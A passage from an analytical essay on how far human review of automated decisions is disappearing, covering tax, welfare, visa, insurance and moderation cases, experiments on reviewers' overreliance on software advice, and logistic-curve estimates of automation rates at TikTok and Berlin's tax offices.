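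Bavarian auditors found a similar problem with returns that the filter had flagged. Their 2018 audit, cited by Netzwerk Steuergerechtigkeit, found that officials had not investigated the facts sufficiently in 57% of flagged cases between 2013 and 2015. Part of the cause was the filter, which lacked data and therefore produced warnings in well over half of the cases, often wrongly. People who see many false warnings have less reason to take the next one seriously. The audit concerned the simplified accounts of small businesses and self-employed people, so the percentages may not apply to employees.

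Bavaria's audit office returned to the subject in 2022 and reported that the income tax filter still had defects more than ten years after its introduction. It wanted better checks of the random sample and suggested special quality teams like those in North Rhine-Westphalia. The finance ministry rejected the teams, saying there was no evidence from across the states that they helped. The auditors replied that nobody could expect evidence from several states when only one had such teams.

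The two sides settled the dispute without any new measurement of accuracy. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2025), the audit office's follow-up, records that the ministry had trained staff and proposed a study to compare two of the risk classes. The auditors considered their concerns largely met. But training doesn't show that the checks improved, and in its last update the ministry was still checking whether the study was feasible.

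These audits also mean that the automation rate is a reliable minimum for the share of returns without a thorough review. In Berlin, software assessed 25% of returns alone in 2024. Officials handled the other 75%, but software does much of the work on those too, and an official may look only at the lines it has flagged, so the actual share without a thorough review is probably well above 25%.

### Sweden and Norway

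A Swedish administrative procedure law that took effect in July 2018 gave agencies general permission to automate decisions. Two years later, the Swedish National Audit Office examined three kinds of automated decision: individuals' annual income tax, parental benefit and the permits people need before learning to drive. It concluded that automation had made the agencies more efficient, but that they did too little to control and follow up the results.

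Tax, benefit and permit decisions all include many simple cases. If an applicant for a driving permit has no relevant illness or offenses, software can check the requirements against official records and approve the permit. If the applicant has epilepsy, a person has to assess medical evidence. The share of driving permits decided automatically therefore depends partly on how many applicants have a complication, and it can't approach 100% unless the agency also lets software judge the difficult cases.

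Norwegian law allows the welfare agency, NAV, to decide cases by software alone, but if the criteria require discretion, it may do so only when the outcome is beyond doubt. The person affected has a right to a manual review afterwards. A benefit for every child under a certain age is easy to automate under this rule. Disability benefit generally isn't, because someone has to judge how far an illness limits a person's ability to work. Student loans are also easy to automate, since the amount depends mainly on facts such as enrollment and income, which Norway's student loan agency, Lånekassen, can get from universities and the tax authority.

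A single automation rate for an agency like NAV would hide these differences. The rate would rise if the agency received more child benefit cases, even though disability claimants would get as much human review as before.

Germany has a stricter rule than Norway for most decisions outside tax and welfare. Since 2017, its general law on administrative procedure has allowed a fully automated decision only if a specific law permits it and the official would have had no discretion. However good the software becomes, this rule limits the growth of automation in areas such as building permits, where officials often have to weigh competing interests.

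### Visas and travel permits

An agency's automation share depends on fixed rules, but also on whether the agency already has trustworthy data and what happens if a decision is wrong. Income tax has very detailed rules, but after eight years of growth, German software still decided only about a quarter of Berlin's returns by itself. Immigration agencies deal with the risk of mistakes much as health insurers do, by using software to speed up approvals while officers handle possible refusals.

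Canada's immigration department has described a model that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad by complexity. The software automatically finds applicants in the most routine group eligible, which broadly means that they are genuine visitors who will leave on time. Officers assess eligibility for everyone else. The model can't refuse anyone or recommend a refusal, and an officer still decides whether each applicant is admissible, which includes checks on security and criminal records.

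The automated share of final decisions on these visas is zero, because an officer examines every case before the visa is issued. But suppose the software finds 400 of 1,000 applicants eligible. Then 40% of eligibility decisions are made without human review. In those 400 cases, no person has judged whether the applicant is a genuine visitor, and doubt about this is a common reason for refusal. Canada would need to publish figures for each step to show how the automated share is changing.

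The sorting also affects the remaining 600 applicants. An officer who knows that the software has already removed the easy approvals may look at the rest with more suspicion. Case statistics record only the outcome, so experiments are needed to test whether officials follow such signals.

Under the EU regulation that created ETIAS, a travel authorization scheme for visitors who don't need a visa, software checks each application against police and border databases and issues the authorization automatically if it finds no match. If it finds one, staff examine the case, and only a national authority can refuse it. The UK's Home Office says that the vast majority of people who apply for its Electronic Travel Authorisation through the app get an automatic decision within minutes, while a small number of cases need further review. This suggests that the UK also leaves refusals to staff, but it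 doesn't prove it, because an automatic decision isn't necessarily an approval.

A scheme like this can greatly increase a country's count of automated decisions without replacing any human review. Before the UK introduced the authorization, most of these visitors traveled without applying for anything in advance. If 10 million people now get one automatically, the count rises by 10 million, but visa officers may still be reviewing as many applications as before.

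### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme automated decisions that went against people. Its welfare agency compared the income that benefit recipients had reported with their tax records to find overpayments. Officers used to examine about 20,000 discrepancies between the two a year and could ask employers for payslips. From 2016 an online system took over most of this work, and by the end of the year it was sending about 20,000 letters a week. At that rate, officers examining 20,000 cases a year would have covered about 2% of the cases.

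The software's central calculation was wrong for many people. Benefits depended on income in each two-week period, but the tax records often showed only a yearly total. If a recipient didn't supply payslips or other details, the system divided the total evenly across the year.

A person might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income while on benefits. Averaged over 26 fortnights, their total earnings of A$26,000 come to A$1,000 a fortnight. The software would treat that A$1,000 as unreported income in every fortnight on benefits and calculate a debt. An officer with the payslips would see that the person owed nothing.

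The scheme also shifted checking from the agency to the recipient, who might have to find payslips from several years earlier. A person who couldn't find them, or never received the letter, could end up with a debt based on the average alone.

Human review returned after about three years, in November 2019, when the government stopped raising debts from averaging alone and began to require other evidence. Later that month, Deanna Amato, one of the recipients, won a Federal Court declaration that her debt had no lawful basis. In a later class action, the court found that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people, or about A$4,100 each, and had collected A$751 million of it. The government agreed to repay what it had collected and to pay A$112 million in compensation. In 2023, a royal commission described the scheme as "neither fair nor legal", and in September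 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million.

Robodebt is a clear exception to the pattern of automating approvals and leaving refusals to people. The agency had the opposite financial incentive to a health insurer, because a welfare agency that automates debt notices expects to bring money in, and a mistaken notice costs it little unless the recipient contests it. Automation can therefore spread quickly to unfavorable decisions when the agency gains from them and the people affected have to prove the software wrong.

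## Experiments and override records on whether human review changes decisions

Officials still handled 75% of Berlin's income tax returns in 2024, but auditors in two other German states found that officials often failed to check returns properly. Most statistics on automation miss such failures because they count a case as reviewed once a person has approved it, even if that person never opened the file. Experiments and records from insurers and public agencies give some idea of how often this happens.

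### The effective unreviewed share

Let $a$ be the automation share and $r$ the fraction of human reviews that are nominal. The effective unreviewed share is then

$$s = a + (1 - a)r$$

The first term covers cases that software decides alone, and the second covers cases that a person approves with almost no chance of changing the outcome. If 40% of decisions are fully automated and half of the reviews are nominal, $s$ is 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.7. Out of 1,000 cases, the organization would report 600 as reviewed, but only 300 would have had a real review.

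The effective share and the automation share can each change without the other. If managers give each reviewer more cases and $r$ rises from 20% to 50%, $s$ rises from 52% to 70%, but no published figure changes. If the organization then stops sending people the 300 cases they were approving unread, its automation share rises from 40% to 70%, but $s$ stays at 70%.

No organization seems to publish $r$. Its value also depends on what one counts as a real review, since an official may check only three lines of a tax return.

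### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Some of the best evidence on very fast review comes from Cigna, the American health insurer. Its PxDx system checks whether the diagnosis on a claim is one for which Cigna considers the test or treatment necessary. If so, software pays the claim; otherwise, a company doctor signs the refusal. In March 2023, ProPublica reported from internal documents that Cigna's doctors had refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to refuse 50 claims at a time.

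The doctors can't have reviewed many of the claims carefully, although an average of 1.2 seconds could include some longer reviews. At that average, 300,000 refusals take 100 hours. If opening and considering a file takes a minute, the doctors could have done so for at most 6,000 claims, so $r$ was at least 98%. If it takes only ten seconds, $r$ was still at least 88%.

Cost helps explain why. Former executives told ProPublica that an ordinary medical refusal, which involved a nurse and a doctor, could cost a few hundred dollars, so for cheap tests it had been less expensive for Cigna to pay the claim. In 2014 the company considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that the change would let it refuse more than 17,800 additional claims a year and save about $2.4 million. That is about $135 per refusal, less than an ordinary refusal could cost.

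Cigna replied that it uses PxDx for only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it pays 94% of the claims automatically, and that the refusals are less than 1% of all its claims. It also says that its medical directors review the claims whose codes don't match. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports that, according to the company, a physician reviews each of these claims individually and gets no more than 50 at a time. The former doctor also mentioned batches of 50, so the disagreement is about what the doctor does with them.

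Cigna's 94% is compatible with ProPublica's figures. Out of 1,000 claims that go through PxDx, software would pay 940 and doctors would get the other 60. If 98% of the doctors' reviews are nominal, only about one of the 1,000 claims gets a real review, even though a doctor is recorded as reviewing every refusal. The effective unreviewed share is then 0.94 + 0.06 × 0.98, or 99.9%. Other insurers say that they automate approvals but leave refusals to people, but how much that tells us depends on how carefully those people review the claims.

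Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Their insurance plans required a medical director to decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that PxDx met this requirement because the company's doctors control the process. The judge rejected that argument. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes his answer that the plan's wording doesn't let an algorithm make the decision just because "a medical director pushes the button". The judge has not ruled on whether the 1.2-second figure is correct.

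Cigna won other parts of the ruling. Courthouse News reported that the judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits because the patients hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), he also found no genuine dispute that Cigna had refused the claims of three of the six plaintiffs without using PxDx. The evidence was a Cigna medical officer's statement that the company sends a separate letter for each PxDx refusal and had sent none to these three. Patients' own accounts are therefore a poor way to count nominal reviews, since half of these plaintiffs had apparently never been through the process they sued over.

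Two named plaintiffs remain after a third left the case in August 2026 (*Joint Stipulation* (2026)). Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and the trial date is November 30, 2027. Both sides proposed an October 29 deadline for the plaintiffs to ask for permission to represent a wider class of patients (*Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026)). If the case goes to trial, the evidence could include records of how long doctors spent on each batch.

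### Profiling the unemployed in Poland

In 2014, Polish job centers began using a scoring program to sort unemployed people into three groups. A counselor interviewed each person and filled in a form, and the software added up the points and proposed a group. About a third of unemployed people ended up in the third group, which had no access to most training and job programs, and nobody could appeal.

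Counselors could change the software's result but did so in only 0.58% of cases, according to ministry data cited by Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska in *Changing social citizenship through information technology*. Yet 49.3% of counselors had made a change at least once. There were 234 unemployed people per counselor on average, so if each person was scored once, 0.58% comes to between one and two changes per counselor. Many counselors evidently knew how to override the software and were willing to do it, but only in exceptional cases.

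The rules discouraged overrides. Counselors had to type a justification if they changed the result but not if they accepted it, and the program warned them that it recorded all changes. They also had little time for the form's 24 questions. The average interview lasted 5.2 minutes in December 2014, and more than two-thirds took four minutes or less in 2015. Jędrzej Niklas, who studied the system, wrote in *Profiling the unemployed*, published in 2018 by the Berlin research institute HIIG, that many clerks treated the computer's result as final, although it was meant only to advise them.

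Counselors also influenced results by choosing which answers to enter, which the override record doesn't show, so we can't conclude that 99.4% of these reviews were nominal. The form had no option for homelessness, for example, so one counselor entered "too much competition" as the obstacle to finding work if a homeless person only lacked an address, and poor "self-presentation" if the problem was hygiene. Some counselors made sure that homeless people ended up in the third group whatever their score. A later study, *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022), found that staff worked around the program without openly correcting it. Nobody could check how this affected the outcomes, and it did not always benefit the unemployed person.

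Poland abandoned the system in 2019, after its Constitutional Tribunal found that the government had regulated the use of personal data in the wrong kind of legal act. The Tribunal did not base its ruling on the low override rate.

### Child-welfare screeners in Allegheny County

Staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, treated their software very differently. When someone calls the county's hotline to report possible child abuse or neglect, a screener decides whether to open an investigation. Since 2016, the screener has seen a score from 1 to 20 that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove the child from home within two years. For the highest scores, the default is to investigate, and a screener needs a supervisor's approval not to.

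For a time, a technical fault caused the program to miscalculate some of its inputs, so screeners sometimes saw a score that was too high or too low. This created an unplanned test of human review. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later calculated the correct scores and found that screeners were less likely to follow the software when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The screeners didn't know about the fault, but they had the caller's account and could look up the family's records themselves.

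This is better evidence than most experiments offer, because the screeners were making real decisions and didn't know anyone would study their response to errors. But a "wrong" score here means one that differed from the score the program should have shown. Even the correct score was only a prediction, and the study can't show whether each child was safe. Screeners also didn't catch every faulty score.

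Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) found that screeners also reduced a racial gap in investigations. If the county had always followed the algorithm, the share of reports it investigated would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children. With the screeners' decisions, the gap was 9 points. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that screeners had disagreed with about a third of the scores. That is more than 50 times the Polish override rate, although disagreeing with a score isn't quite the same as changing a proposed category.

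### Experiments with wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers can plant wrong advice and count how often people accept it, and even experts often do. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms using suggestions that the radiologists believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the ten training images but deliberately wrong for 12 of the 40 images that followed.

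| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half of these images wrong. The sample was small. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so radiologists may be more careful at work. But almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, which should have made the errors easier to notice than in a hospital where the software is nearly always right.

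Discriminatory advice may be even harder to catch. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) ran an experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a fair AI system or a discriminatory one. They were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so human review in this setting did nothing to filter out the unfair recommendations.

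That isn't very surprising given what a reviewer can see. If software recommends Marco over Giulia for a job, that may look reasonable, because Marco might well be the better candidate. The bias shows up only as a pattern across hundreds of such choices. An employer could find it by comparing selection rates, without reviewing individual cases. The Allegheny screeners did narrow a racial gap one case at a time, but they worked with the same tool for years and had information it lacked.

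People don't necessarily trust software more than human advisers. In three Dutch experiments, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) gave participants the same advice and attributed it to either an algorithm or a human expert. They found no sign that people followed the algorithm more. In one experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched ethnic stereotypes, regardless of its source. The 1,345 civil servants in the last experiment didn't show this pattern. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that officials had become more alert to discrimination after a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud. If so, the quality of review can change within a few years even if the software and the rules stay the same.

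### Checking the output of language models

A language model's draft decision, unlike a score of 17 out of 20, usually comes with fluent reasons. A reviewer may have to work through the case again to notice that one of them is false.

Training people about AI doesn't solve this. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. These doctors scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for those who got advice without errors. Since only half of the first group's cases came with flawed advice, the loss on those cases was probably about twice the 12-point gap.

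In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Shaw and Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and the option of asking an AI assistant, which they had secretly set to answer some of the puzzles wrongly. Accuracy was 25 percentage points higher than among people with no assistant when the assistant was right, and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Participants followed the faulty answers about 73% of the time and overruled them about 20% of the time. They did better when they got a small payment for correct answers and immediate feedback. Few reviewers at work get either. For example, a caseworker who approves a mistaken refusal may never hear about it.

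The puzzles have intuitive answers that are wrong, and the participants weren't professionals, so the 73% can't serve as an estimate of $r$ for benefit officers or loan underwriters. But as in the trial of doctors, people given bad advice did worse than people given none. A reviewer who starts from the software's answer may therefore be a weaker safeguard than a person who decides the case alone.

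### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Laws that require human review may do harm if review often fails. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argues this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), based on 41 policies from around the world. These policies rely on people to spot an algorithm's mistakes, but Green concludes from the experimental evidence that they mostly can't. An agency can still cite the human reviewer to justify adopting a system that would otherwise seem too inaccurate or unfair. When the system then harms someone, the blame falls on the caseworker who approved the decision, although managers and vendors had much more control over how the system worked.

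Green wants to shift the burden of proof to the agency rather than remove human reviewers. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to show that using one is appropriate and produce evidence that the planned form of oversight works. The public could then examine and reject that case.

Defenders of oversight reply that these failures come from bad working conditions rather than a fixed human limitation. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz et al., 2024) argues that a reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to stay attentive, and the right intentions. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the Polish case, similarly finds that policy, organization, professional norms and technology shape whether frontline staff can oversee software. The Allegheny screeners had outside information and regularly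 used their authority to disagree, whereas the Polish counselors had about five minutes and saw a warning on the screen.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) found that people relied less on wrong advice when the software made them think first, for instance by asking for their own decision before showing its recommendation. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most, so an employer that chooses software by how much its staff like it may choose a design that reduces overreliance less.

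This reply is right that review can work, but it answers only part of Green's argument. Good conditions for review cost money, and organizations usually adopt the software to save money. Cigna's process was cheap because its doctors didn't open the files. A law that requires a reviewer leaves that incentive in place unless it also requires enough time for the review or a test of whether it works. EU guidance on automated decisions says reviewers need authority and competence, but it sets no minimum for how many errors they should catch.

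### What a low override rate can mean

An agency might want to use its override rate as that test. The trouble is that the rate depends on the software as well as on the reviewers. If $e$ is the share of recommendations that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong ones that reviewers catch, and $f$ the share of correct ones that they mistakenly overturn, the override rate is

$$o = ed + (1 - e)f$$

Two invented offices, each with 10,000 reviewed cases, can have the same rate for opposite reasons:

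| | Good software, careful staff | Bad software, inattentive staff |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 50 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations caught | 45 | 45 |
| Correct recommendations overturned | 5 | 5 |
| Override rate | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 10 | 960 |

Both rates are close to the Polish 0.58%. A high override rate is also ambiguous, because staff may be overturning good recommendations out of distrust or prejudice.

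The agency can distinguish the offices by planting cases in which it knows the recommendation is wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. Of 200 planted errors, staff in the first office would catch about 180 and staff in the second about nine. Airports already test baggage screeners this way, by occasionally adding the image of a weapon to a real X-ray. An agency would have to use invented applicants or stop the planted decisions before they reach real applicants.

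The result also gives an estimate of $r$, the share of reviews that are nominal. If a real review catches a share $c$ of planted errors and a nominal one catches none, then the overall share caught is $d = (1 - r)c$. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors when they have plenty of time, but only 45% in their normal work. Then $r$ is 1 − 0.45/0.9, or 50%.

To test how well reviewers catch real errors, planted errors have to be about as subtle and as rare as real ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when one image in a hundred did. An agency that plants an error in every tenth case would therefore make its staff look more attentive than they usually are. Reviewers may also catch a smaller share of errors as the software improves, because errors become rarer.

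In a blind second review, which requires no invented errors, a second official decides a random sample of the same cases without seeing the recommendation or the first official's decision. Careful people also disagree, so the agency needs a third official to decide the cases blind and measure how often. If the two blind reviewers differ from each other in 4% of cases but from the approved decisions in 13%, the software has probably led the first reviewers to answers they wouldn't have reached alone. This requires two extra full reviews for every sampled case, but a few hundred cases would be enough to detect a gap of that size. The Polish ministry already recorded every override and the length of the interviews. A sample like this would have shown whether its counselors left 99.4% of results unchanged because they agreed with them.

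## Estimating how fast human review is disappearing

In early 2026, TikTok's share of video removals made by software alone rose by 9.7 percentage points in one quarter. Berlin's tax offices took about four years to raise their share of automated assessments by a similar amount. Percentage points are a poor unit for comparing the two, because the same rise removes a larger fraction of the remaining human work when the automated share is already high. A rise from 50% to 59% cuts the share of cases handled by people by about a fifth, while a rise from 90% to 99% cuts it by nine-tenths.

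### Log-odds and the logistic curve

The usual remedy is to convert the automation share $a$ to log-odds:

$$\ln\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right)$$

The fraction in brackets is the number of automated decisions for every reviewed one. At 50% it is 1, so the log-odds are 0. At 90% there are nine automated decisions for each reviewed one, and the log-odds are 2.20. At 99% they are 4.60, and at 10%, −2.20. Log-odds have no upper or lower limit, so they can keep rising at a steady rate without the automated share ever reaching 100%.

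If the log-odds rise by the same amount $\beta$ every year, the share follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$a(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha + \beta t)}}$$

While automation is rare, the automated share of decisions multiplies by about $e^{\beta}$ each year. It rises fastest at 50%, by roughly 25$\beta$ percentage points a year. Near 100%, the share that humans still review shrinks by a factor of about $e^{\beta}$ each year. The log-odds of the automated share follow a straight line over time, and an ordinary regression can estimate its slope, $\beta$.

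### TikTok's removals

Between the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, TikTok's worldwide removals not made by automation fell from 22.7 million to 6.0 million. Their share of all removals fell from 12.9% to 3.3%, and the log-odds of automated removal rose from 1.90 to 3.39. The human-handled share halved twice in 13 weeks, or once every six to seven weeks.

This rate did not continue into the next quarter. If the log-odds had risen by the same amount again, software would have made 99.2% of removals in the second quarter of 2026, leaving about 1.4 million for people. TikTok reported 97.4% and 5.0 million. A one-off shift or a change of definition fits these figures better than a steady trend.

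A longer series of TikTok's removal figures gives a more believable rate. The Verge Today's *Tiktok transparency report moderation 113 million videos* puts automated removals at about 48 million of 113 million (42%) in the second quarter of 2022. CBR's *TikTok releases its Q2 2023 Community Guidelines Enforcement Report* gives 66.4 million of 106.5 million (62%) a year later, and ICT Frame's *TikTok Q2 2025 Enforcement Report* gives 164.0 million of 189.6 million (86%) for the second quarter of 2025. The 80% that TikTok announced in October 2024 probably refers to the second quarter of that year, since its comparison figure of 62% matches the second quarter of 2023. The series has no figure for 2021.

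| Period | Automation share | Log-odds | Rise per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2020 | 9.3% | −2.28 | |
| April–June 2022 | 42% | −0.30 | 1.21 |
| April–June 2023 | 62.4% | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| April–June 2024 | 80% | 1.39 | 0.88 |
| April–June 2025 | 86.5% | 1.86 | 0.47 |
| April–June 2026 | 97.4% | 3.60 | 1.75 |

A regression through these six points gives a slope of 0.97 a year, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.77 to 1.16. At that rate, the human-handled share now halves about every nine months. This is fast, but only a sixth of the rate estimated from the single quarter.

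The jump also seems less strange given the longer trend. A line fitted to the five points up to mid-2025 has a slope of 0.90 and predicts 95.5% for the second quarter of 2026. The actual figure, 97.4%, is well inside the 95% prediction interval of 85% to 99%. The same line predicts 93% for the last quarter of 2025, when TikTok reported only 87%, so the jump began well below the trend and ended above it.

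These intervals assume that the points scatter randomly around the line, so they don't allow for changes in what TikTok counts. CBR's summary for 2023 describes videos "removed through automated systems", while ICT Frame's for 2025 describes videos "detected and taken down" by automated technology. A removal that software flagged and a moderator confirmed might fit the second description but not the first.

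Fitting the curve to individual removals would make the uncertainty look far too small. With 184 million removals in a quarter, the sampling error in the log-odds is about 0.0004, but the yearly points fall about 0.3 from the fitted line. Most of that error comes from changes in software, policy and reporting, so a larger number of removals would not reduce it.

### Breaks in the series

A regression can allow for a break by adding a step:

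$$\ln\left(\frac{a}{1-a}\right) = \alpha + \beta t + \gamma B$$

Here $B$ is 0 before the break and 1 after it, and $\gamma$ is the size of the step. Suppose TikTok's series broke in January 2026, when the joint venture took over its US service. The table has only one point after that date, so the step fits that point exactly. The slope is then 0.90, the same as for the earlier five points, and the step is 0.56. The estimated rate hardly depends on whether there was a break, but we need several more quarters of data to tell whether the slope itself has changed.

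The dates of breaks in a series should come from documents rather than from the chart, because adding a step wherever a series jumps can make it look smooth. Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes* is a good example of such a document. It records that bugs led the company to revise its figures for comment removals in the third quarter of 2023, and shows the original numbers beside the revised ones.

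Outsiders have to infer what changed at TikTok. Maynard's dataset breaks down removals by policy only from the last quarter of 2025, so TikTok's reporting evidently changed around then. Corporate Samachar (2026) reported that TikTok removed fewer comments that quarter because it had begun demoting inappropriate ones instead. If TikTok also began demoting borderline videos that moderators used to remove, human removals would fall even if moderators examined as many videos as before.

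### Berlin's tax offices and the problem of ceilings

Berlin's automation rate for income tax is a slower and cleaner series, with nine yearly figures. The log-odds rose from −3.08 in 2016 to −1.08 in 2024. They rose by 0.57 and 0.42 in the first two years, just after the law began to allow fully automated assessments, but by no more than 0.22 in any year after 2018. A line fitted to all nine points has a slope of 0.22 a year and reaches 50% in 2028. A line fitted from 2018 onward has a slope of 0.17, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.19, and reaches 50% in 2030.

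The later start is easier to defend because the line fitted to the full period fits badly at both ends. With either start, human review is disappearing several times more slowly in Berlin's tax offices than in TikTok's removals.

Both forecasts assume that software could eventually assess every return. If the share can't rise above some ceiling $L$, the straight line appears in a different quantity, $\ln(a/(L-a))$. Berlin probably has a ceiling, since the software sends a random sample of returns to officials and taxpayers can get human review by writing an explanation. Nobody knows how high it is, and the figures so far can't reveal it:

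| Curve fitted to 2018–2024 | Typical error, in percentage points | Forecast for 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line in percentage points | 0.5 | 39% |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 100% | 0.5 | 48% |
| Logistic with a ceiling of 50% | 0.4 | 39% |

All three curves fit about equally well, yet their forecasts differ by nine points. The 95% prediction interval for the ordinary logistic curve runs from 44% to 53%, which excludes the other two forecasts. Intervals like this assume that the chosen curve is correct, but the choice of curve is the larger source of uncertainty here.

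A ceiling can be measured only once a series has flattened. Upstart's share has stayed near 91% since mid-2024, so a ceiling of 91% or 92% fits the series well. Upstart could still exceed that ceiling by automating its checks on car and home loans.

Ceilings can also change. Knudson (1991), in *Incorporating Technological Change in Diffusion Models*, studied the spread of semi-dwarf wheat in the United States and found that a fixed logistic curve fitted less well than a model that let the ceiling change and farmers abandon a variety. Better software could similarly raise the ceiling on automation, or a new law could lower it.

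### When the number of reviews still grows

If the total number of decisions grows at a rate $g$ and the share follows a logistic curve, the number of human reviews changes at the rate

$$g - \beta a$$

These are continuous rates, so small values such as 0.04 are close to ordinary yearly percentages. In Berlin, $\beta a$ is 0.17 × 0.25, or about 0.04, so returns would have to grow about 4% a year for officials to get as many cases as before. TikTok's removals would have to grow about 2.6-fold a year for its moderators to get as many as before. At Upstart, the human share fell at a rate of 0.33 a year between 2017 and 2019, but total loans grew at 0.56, so the number of loans that involved a person rose at 0.23 a year.

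People may also be doing more of their reviewing after videos are removed. In the first quarter of 2026, TikTok reinstated 8.8 million videos after further review, according to IT-Online, while people removed 6.0 million. If moderators decided most of those reinstatements, they reversed more removals than they made.

### What models of competitive delegation predict

A fitted curve shows how fast human review is disappearing, but not why. One possible explanation is competition. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that companies that let AI guide their decisions will outpace those that refuse, and that each gain in efficiency makes their dependence on AI harder to undo. If so, organizations should adopt AI faster as their rivals do, and should rarely bring human reviewers back. Formal models support parts of this prediction, but their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

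The closest match is an older model of how companies adopt any new practice, from Abrahamson and Rosenkopf's *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*. It assumes that companies can't easily tell whether an innovation will be profitable. As more rivals adopt it, the holdouts fear that they will perform below average if it works. Each company adopts once this pressure is strong enough to overcome its reluctance. In the simulations, most companies could end up adopting an innovation even when most expected to lose money on it.

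But the process can also stop early, as Rosenkopf and Abrahamson (1999) explain in *Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion*. In a group of ten lenders, the first might drop human review without any pressure, the second once one rival has, the third once two have, and so on until all ten have dropped it. If the third lender instead waits for three rivals, the process stops at two lenders, because the fourth is also waiting for three. The model is therefore as compatible with a plateau at 20% as with a rise to 100%, and which one occurs may depend on a single company.

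Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model competition differently. Automating a task saves a company $s$, but the worker it lays off then buys less, which costs the whole industry $\ell$ in sales. With $N$ identical companies, each bears only $\ell/N$ of that loss. Each further task is harder to automate, at a rate $k$. The most profitable share of tasks to automate, within the limits of 0% and 100%, is

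$$\alpha = \frac{s - \ell/N}{k}$$

If the wage is 1, AI costs 0.30, $\ell = 0.35$, $k = 1$ and there are seven companies, each company automates 65% of its tasks. If they could agree to maximize their joint profit, they would automate only 35%.

Rivals' automation rates don't appear in the formula, so a company would automate 65% whether its rivals automated everything or nothing. In the basic model, competition raises the level of automation, but one company's adoption doesn't prompt another's. The model covers a single period, so it can't be used to predict how fast automation will spread, and automation could stay at the equilibrium level permanently. The model is about replacing workers in general, but a company could automate a task and still pay someone to check the result.

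Other models do produce an S-curve over time, but without competing companies. In Huang and Vishnoi (2026), *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, one person repeatedly chooses how much work to give to an AI system. The delegated share $p$ changes according to

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \kappa\, p(1-p)\,(\text{AI's performance advantage})$$

Dividing both sides by $p(1-p)$ shows that the log-odds rise at a rate of $\kappa$ times the advantage, so they follow a straight line if the advantage is constant. If the person's skills fade from lack of practice, the advantage grows and the line steepens. The person ends up either delegating everything with no skill left or delegating nothing with full skill, and a small difference at the start can determine which.

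*Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (2026) compares people who use AI to complement their own work with people who use it as a substitute. In its model, both do better than people without AI, but the first kind of user can't persist once the second appears among them. If companies behaved the same way, those that kept human reviewers alongside the software would lose ground to those that removed them. The model assumes that strategies spread according to their payoffs, so a law that requires reviewers, or customers who prefer them, could change the result.

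In other models, imitation stops before everyone has adopted AI. *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (2026), for example, includes a cost of using AI that grows with the number of users, so the advantage of using it can vanish as adoption spreads.

### Evidence that would count against them

A lasting plateau in automation would count against the claim that competition pushes human review toward zero, but only if the mix of cases isn't the cause. In *Idempotent Equilibrium Analysis of Hybrid Workflow Allocation* (2025), software quickly takes over routine tasks while people keep the complex ones, so automation can level off because few routine tasks are left. Upstart competes with many other lenders, and the automated share of its loans has not risen for two years. This is some evidence against the strong version of the claim, but it comes from one company with a changing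 mix of loans. A plateau within each type of loan across many lenders would be much better evidence, especially if the most automated lenders were not gaining customers.

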